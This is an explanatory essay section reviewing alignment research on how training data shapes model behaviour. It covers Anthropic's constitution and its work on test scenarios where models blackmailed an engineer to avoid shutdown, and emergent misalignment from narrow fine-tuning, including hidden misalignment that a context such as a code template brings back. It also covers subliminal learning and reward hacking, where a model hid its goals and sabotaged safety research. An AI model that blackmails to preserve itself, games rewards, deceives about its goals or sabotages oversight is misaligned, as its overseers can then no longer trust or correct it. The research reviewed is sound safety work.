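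Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar approach. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes at length the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. The constitution plays a central role in training and takes precedence over Anthropic's other guidance for Claude. Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will make Claude more likely to develop good values.

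*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers, provides some experimental support for this. The researchers wanted to correct a failure in fictional test scenarios, where Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in these scenarios the model worked on its own with software tools. The researchers concluded that it had fallen back on expectations about how an AI behaves, which it had learned from its pretraining text. In one such scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

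They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when all the datasets had the same number of examples, so the improvement did not come from having more of them.

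The most efficient dataset was less like the test and consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens of it worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The result also depended on how the responses were written. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%.

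Training on near-copies of the test also made a good score on it weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, none of them written to resemble the test. Training on a large set of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless, and models trained on the documents still did better than models that weren't.

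These results suggest that training can carry over to quite different situations when it includes the reasons for an action. But the developer was testing its own models, in a limited number of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and they do not expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents. OpenAI found that the effect of such documents faded on less similar tests, which is another reason for caution.

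### Which kinds of variety matter

Some alignment researchers want to go further and train models on the decisions that would matter most if AI became very powerful, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power, and how to think about their own goals. Otherwise, developers have to hope that a model trained to be helpful in small tasks will also make these decisions well.

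Under the proposal, developers would add new types of decision and present each one in many settings, with different details, lengths and amounts of reasoning. This variety is meant to keep a model from tying good behaviour to details that should not matter. Even a small share of such examples might help, as moving the coin in 2% of levels did.

The main objection is that nobody knows in advance which kinds of variety are needed. CoinRun's training levels varied greatly in layout and obstacles but not in the position of the coin, the one variation that mattered. Langosco and colleagues knew what to change because they had designed the test. A language model's developer might vary the topic, tone and length of thousands of examples of honesty without including a case in which a lie would go undetected. The model could then learn to be honest only when someone can check.

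It is impossible to try every combination of details in a scenario. Ten details with five options each already give about 9.8 million combinations. A model does not need to train on all of them, just as a network does not need to train on a molecule in every orientation. But a single detail, such as whether anyone is watching, can completely change what a model does.

A model may also recognise that scenarios are invented. If so, it might learn to behave well whenever a situation resembles a test, and the more dramatic a situation is, the more it will resemble one. Training would then improve test results without improving behaviour in a real emergency. More varied and realistic examples should make this less likely.

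Training a model to reason about its own goals creates a further difficulty. Suppose most of its training rewards it for keeping users engaged, and a few examples then teach it to conclude that it only wants to help. A model that reasons well might detect the conflict and reject the conclusion. The effect of those examples would be more likely to last if they agreed with the rest of the training.

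Some people would therefore aim for a simpler target than a full set of human values, such as following the instructions of particular people, because there may be fewer borderline cases to cover. But Clymer and colleagues' reward models did not reliably learn even to recognise whether a response followed an instruction, so a simpler target would still need examples that distinguish it from similar targets.

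Anthropic's experience supports both the proposal and the main objection to it. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to chats in which users made harmful requests. Although the tools were never useful for the requests, reinforcement learning that included these chats improved behaviour in the blackmail scenarios and similar tests faster than training on the original chats alone. The presence of tools was an obvious thing to vary in hindsight, but Anthropic varied it only after its models had misbehaved in tests that included tools.

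## From 2025: narrow training data with broad effects on behaviour

In Anthropic's experiments, a small set of well-chosen examples improved Claude's behaviour in situations quite unlike the examples. Bad examples can have equally broad effects. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

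### Insecure code

The training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that an attacker could exploit. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

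In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on a version of the data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in these models. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on whether the user had asked for the flaws.

Controls matter here because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions on a question-and-answer website. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more.

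### Other datasets and other models

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice makes it broadly misaligned at least as effectively as fine-tuning it on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not just a loss of that training.

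Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which models trained on medical, financial and sports datasets gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively.

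A very small change to a model can cause emergent misalignment. Many of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. LoRA's addition is the product of two thin matrices, one with *r* columns and the other with *r* rows, where *r* is called the rank. At rank 1 the addition has only 8,000 adjustable numbers, and a single rank-1 addition can be enough to cause the misalignment.

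The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two models were clearly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were more misaligned with one seed but not the other.

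In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. In their score, 0 means no change and 1 means every answer is now bad. A model whose rate of bad answers rose from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it had moved half the distance from 20% to 100%.

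| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and no model was as large as the two in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found the effect.

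The choice of test questions may explain part of the disagreement, because a model can seem unaffected on one set and clearly changed on another. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight selected questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18.

The effect appears in GPT-4o, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so it does not depend on one developer's design. This is weaker evidence that data matter more than architecture, because nearly all of these models are transformers trained on similar web text and turned into similar assistants. Comparing them cannot show how much the shared design contributes.

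The same 13 datasets had almost no effect on Qwen3.8 and a large effect on Ministral, so the fine-tuning data alone do not determine the result. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's architecture may explain the difference. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and LoRA did not change the parts of the other 48 that combine information across tokens. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced misalignment in Qwen3.5, which also combines full attention with other kinds of layers. This design therefore does not rule out misalignment, though the details of the fine-tuning may matter.

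### Why training favours the broad change

Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, discussed why a model trained to write insecure code does not remain helpful in every other way in a mid-2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. A chat model produces the words of a character, the assistant. A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be strange, and hardly occurs in the pretraining text. A generally malicious character is more common there, so training is more likely to produce it. Evans stressed that this is not a full explanation.

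To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the pretraining text makes a generally malicious writer 100 times as probable as one who sabotages only code. Both would write the insecure code, so even 6,000 examples of it leave the odds at 100 to 1. Now suppose the training set also contains helpful answers to ordinary questions, which the code-only saboteur always gives and the generally malicious writer gives half the time. Each of these answers halves the odds, so after seven the code-only saboteur is more probable.

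Other evidence suggests that the broad change is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Anna Soligo and others that compared the two solutions on measures of efficiency and stability and found the broad one much easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning rate schedules when training on risky financial advice. None produced a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

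Stopping training early may still help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment became detectable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment increased in most cases as the training loss fell. The two results are compatible because the loss can keep falling after a model has learned a task, as the model assigns higher probability to the words in the training examples.

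Wang and colleagues found some support for Evans's account inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They call one of these features a "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

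In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. If the malicious character comes from such text, the effect of a few thousand fine-tuning examples depends on the pretraining data.

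Li and colleagues dispute that the model simply switches to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal vector for each test prompt was from the average vector for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. When they told models to act evil without fine-tuning them, the average correlation was only −0.08.

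The correlations behind that second average vary widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in another model. Fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation in Olmo, −0.65. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which makes a correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts.

Their experiment on format is more convincing because it changed the training data directly. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as conversations about programming. The same content had a stronger effect as advice than as code, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A model that had simply learned "be evil" from the content should have been less sensitive to the format.

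### Misalignment that remains hidden

Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples was enough to make it behave well again on their tests. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similar rapid recovery largely to response length. When the good and bad examples had comparable lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

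A model can also behave well on the usual tests but badly on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to write its answers inside a Python template like those in the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With the same template and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was still 22.3%.

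The helpful conversations had ruled out a generally malicious assistant, as in the example with the odds. But the model still learned to misbehave when writing code, and also when answering questions about other subjects if the answer had to look like code.

The trigger can also be a topic. In another training set, recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o trained on this set gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the question was about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who did not know about the recipes would have little reason to test for this.

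Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the bad examples did not solve the problem either, because models could pass the standard tests and still be misaligned when a prompt resembled the coding data.

### Harmless facts that add up

A training set can have broad effects even if it contains no bad behaviour. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called "weird generalization". They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about one person, such as a favourite composer, written as the assistant's answers to questions about itself. The facts all fitted Adolf Hitler, but none mentioned him or his politics.

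Evans told Qureshi that the model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed Hitler's political views, including a wish to expand Germany's territory. Similar experiments worked with US presidents, including early ones who have much less text about them online.

Each fact is true of many people, but a combination can identify one person. If each fact were true of one person in three, independently of the others, about 21 facts would single out one person among 10 billion. The model could connect the facts to Hitler because its pretraining data included text about him. Checking the examples one at a time would not reveal the problem.

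Some training data lead to misalignment without pointing to a particular person. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while one trained on popular tastes did not. This is much harder to explain than why a model trained on facts about Hitler adopts Hitler's politics.

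### The same answers after a different instruction

Tan and colleagues also showed that an instruction placed before the training examples can change what a model learns from them. They took school mathematics problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before the same examples and trained the model again. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals.

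They call this inoculation prompting. They argue that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has less to change. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss on that word then falls from 4.6 to 0.11. The push that training gives to the word's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Training therefore does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

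The method also works against emergent misalignment. Placing "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unusual tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's meaning mattered, because a similar sentence that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect.

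Tan and colleagues think this explains Betley's control experiment. When a request says the insecure code is for teaching, insecure code is already the expected answer, so training on it should change the model's general behaviour less.

As with mixed training data, some misalignment can remain hidden. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found that it gave misaligned answers when a test prompt also said that the task was for educational purposes. After inoculation, the original instruction or harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning, could bring the bad behaviour back.

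The visible content of a training answer is therefore not enough to predict its effect. The same insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, or misaligned only in certain contexts, depending on the request that precedes it. The request is part of the data, so this is consistent with the view that data determine behaviour. But the view is harder to apply, because a developer has to know both what an example contains and how a particular model will generalise from it.

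### Preferences hidden in numbers

In the experiments described so far, a person who saw the whole training set could probably guess what the model might learn from it. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case they called subliminal learning, where such a guess seems impossible.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love a certain animal, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists but never receives the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

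Cloud and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Qwen model, using wolves. The share of its answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4% afterwards.

Evans told Qureshi that the effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model, and that a trait may pass to one student but not to another. The numbers therefore do not contain a code for "wolf" that any model could read. Evans's explanation is that changing a model's preference among animals also slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights that learns to generate those numbers partly recreates the change in preference.

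Two toy models, each with one adjustable weight, *w*, show why the starting model matters. Both write the number *w*, but model A's liking for owls is *w*, while model B's is 2 − *w*. Both start with *w* = 1, so they behave identically at first. Training a copy of A to have a liking of 3 sets its *w* to 3, so it now writes 3. If a second copy of A learns to write 3, its liking for owls also rises to 3. If B learns from the same data, its liking falls to −1, because it connects numbers and owls differently.

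The same reasoning applies to a large network if the changes are small. Let δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be the matrix describing how each weight affects the numbers. The teacher's numbers differ from the student's by about *J*δ. A small gradient descent step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The dot product of this change and δ is proportional to |*J*δ|², which is never negative. Imitating the numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the student had different starting weights, δ would not correspond to any particular change in its behaviour.

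This calculation applies to a teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning. In the wolf experiment, the teacher had the student's original weights and was only given an extra instruction, so the calculation applies there only if the instruction acts much like a small change in weights.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on the rank of the LoRA addition. The share of answers that mentioned a wolf was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. It also generally disappeared when the background instruction in the test differed from the one in training, even if that instruction only stated the model's name and developer. With an empty instruction in the test, the share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

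They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This describes their own experiments well, but LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, so the effect could still occur in practice. Evans also says similar effects occur in very small neural networks, which suggests LoRA may not be the whole explanation.

In subliminal learning, the number lists carry only traces of how one particular model works and no information about wolves, whereas the teacher's answers in the distillation of image models carried information about the images. The lists' effect depends on the student's starting weights, so in this case the dataset does not determine behaviour by itself.

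### When cheating earns a reward

In all of these experiments, models were fine-tuned on fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers instead. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice and for insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned. It sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already represented such a character before this training.

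In these experiments, the researchers rewarded bad answers on purpose. Developers can also do so by accident, for example when a model can pass the automated tests of its code without solving the problem. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat this way during realistic training on coding tasks.

The model also behaved worse in other situations. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it wanted as much reward as possible, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. Evans told Qureshi that when the researchers had the model help with safety research in a real software project, it tried to sabotage the work.

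Cheating does not always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It deceived people more often and was more likely to undermine oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned by their definition, which requires malicious, illegal or unethical answers. The two results may differ partly because the teams measured different things.

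MacDiarmid and colleagues tried further training on human feedback as a remedy. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this left a model that was misaligned in some contexts but not in others. Another remedy was inoculation, in which the instructions say that cheating is allowed on a task. A model that cheats is then doing nothing forbidden, and training is less likely to make it behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic has used this method in training its own models.

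Dubiński and colleagues tested how well inoculation might work under conditions closer to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on their own answers, or on answers that included written reasoning. Both methods left less hidden misalignment than training on ordinary examples, but some could still be triggered. They did not use reinforcement learning itself, so it is uncertain how much hidden misalignment would remain after it.
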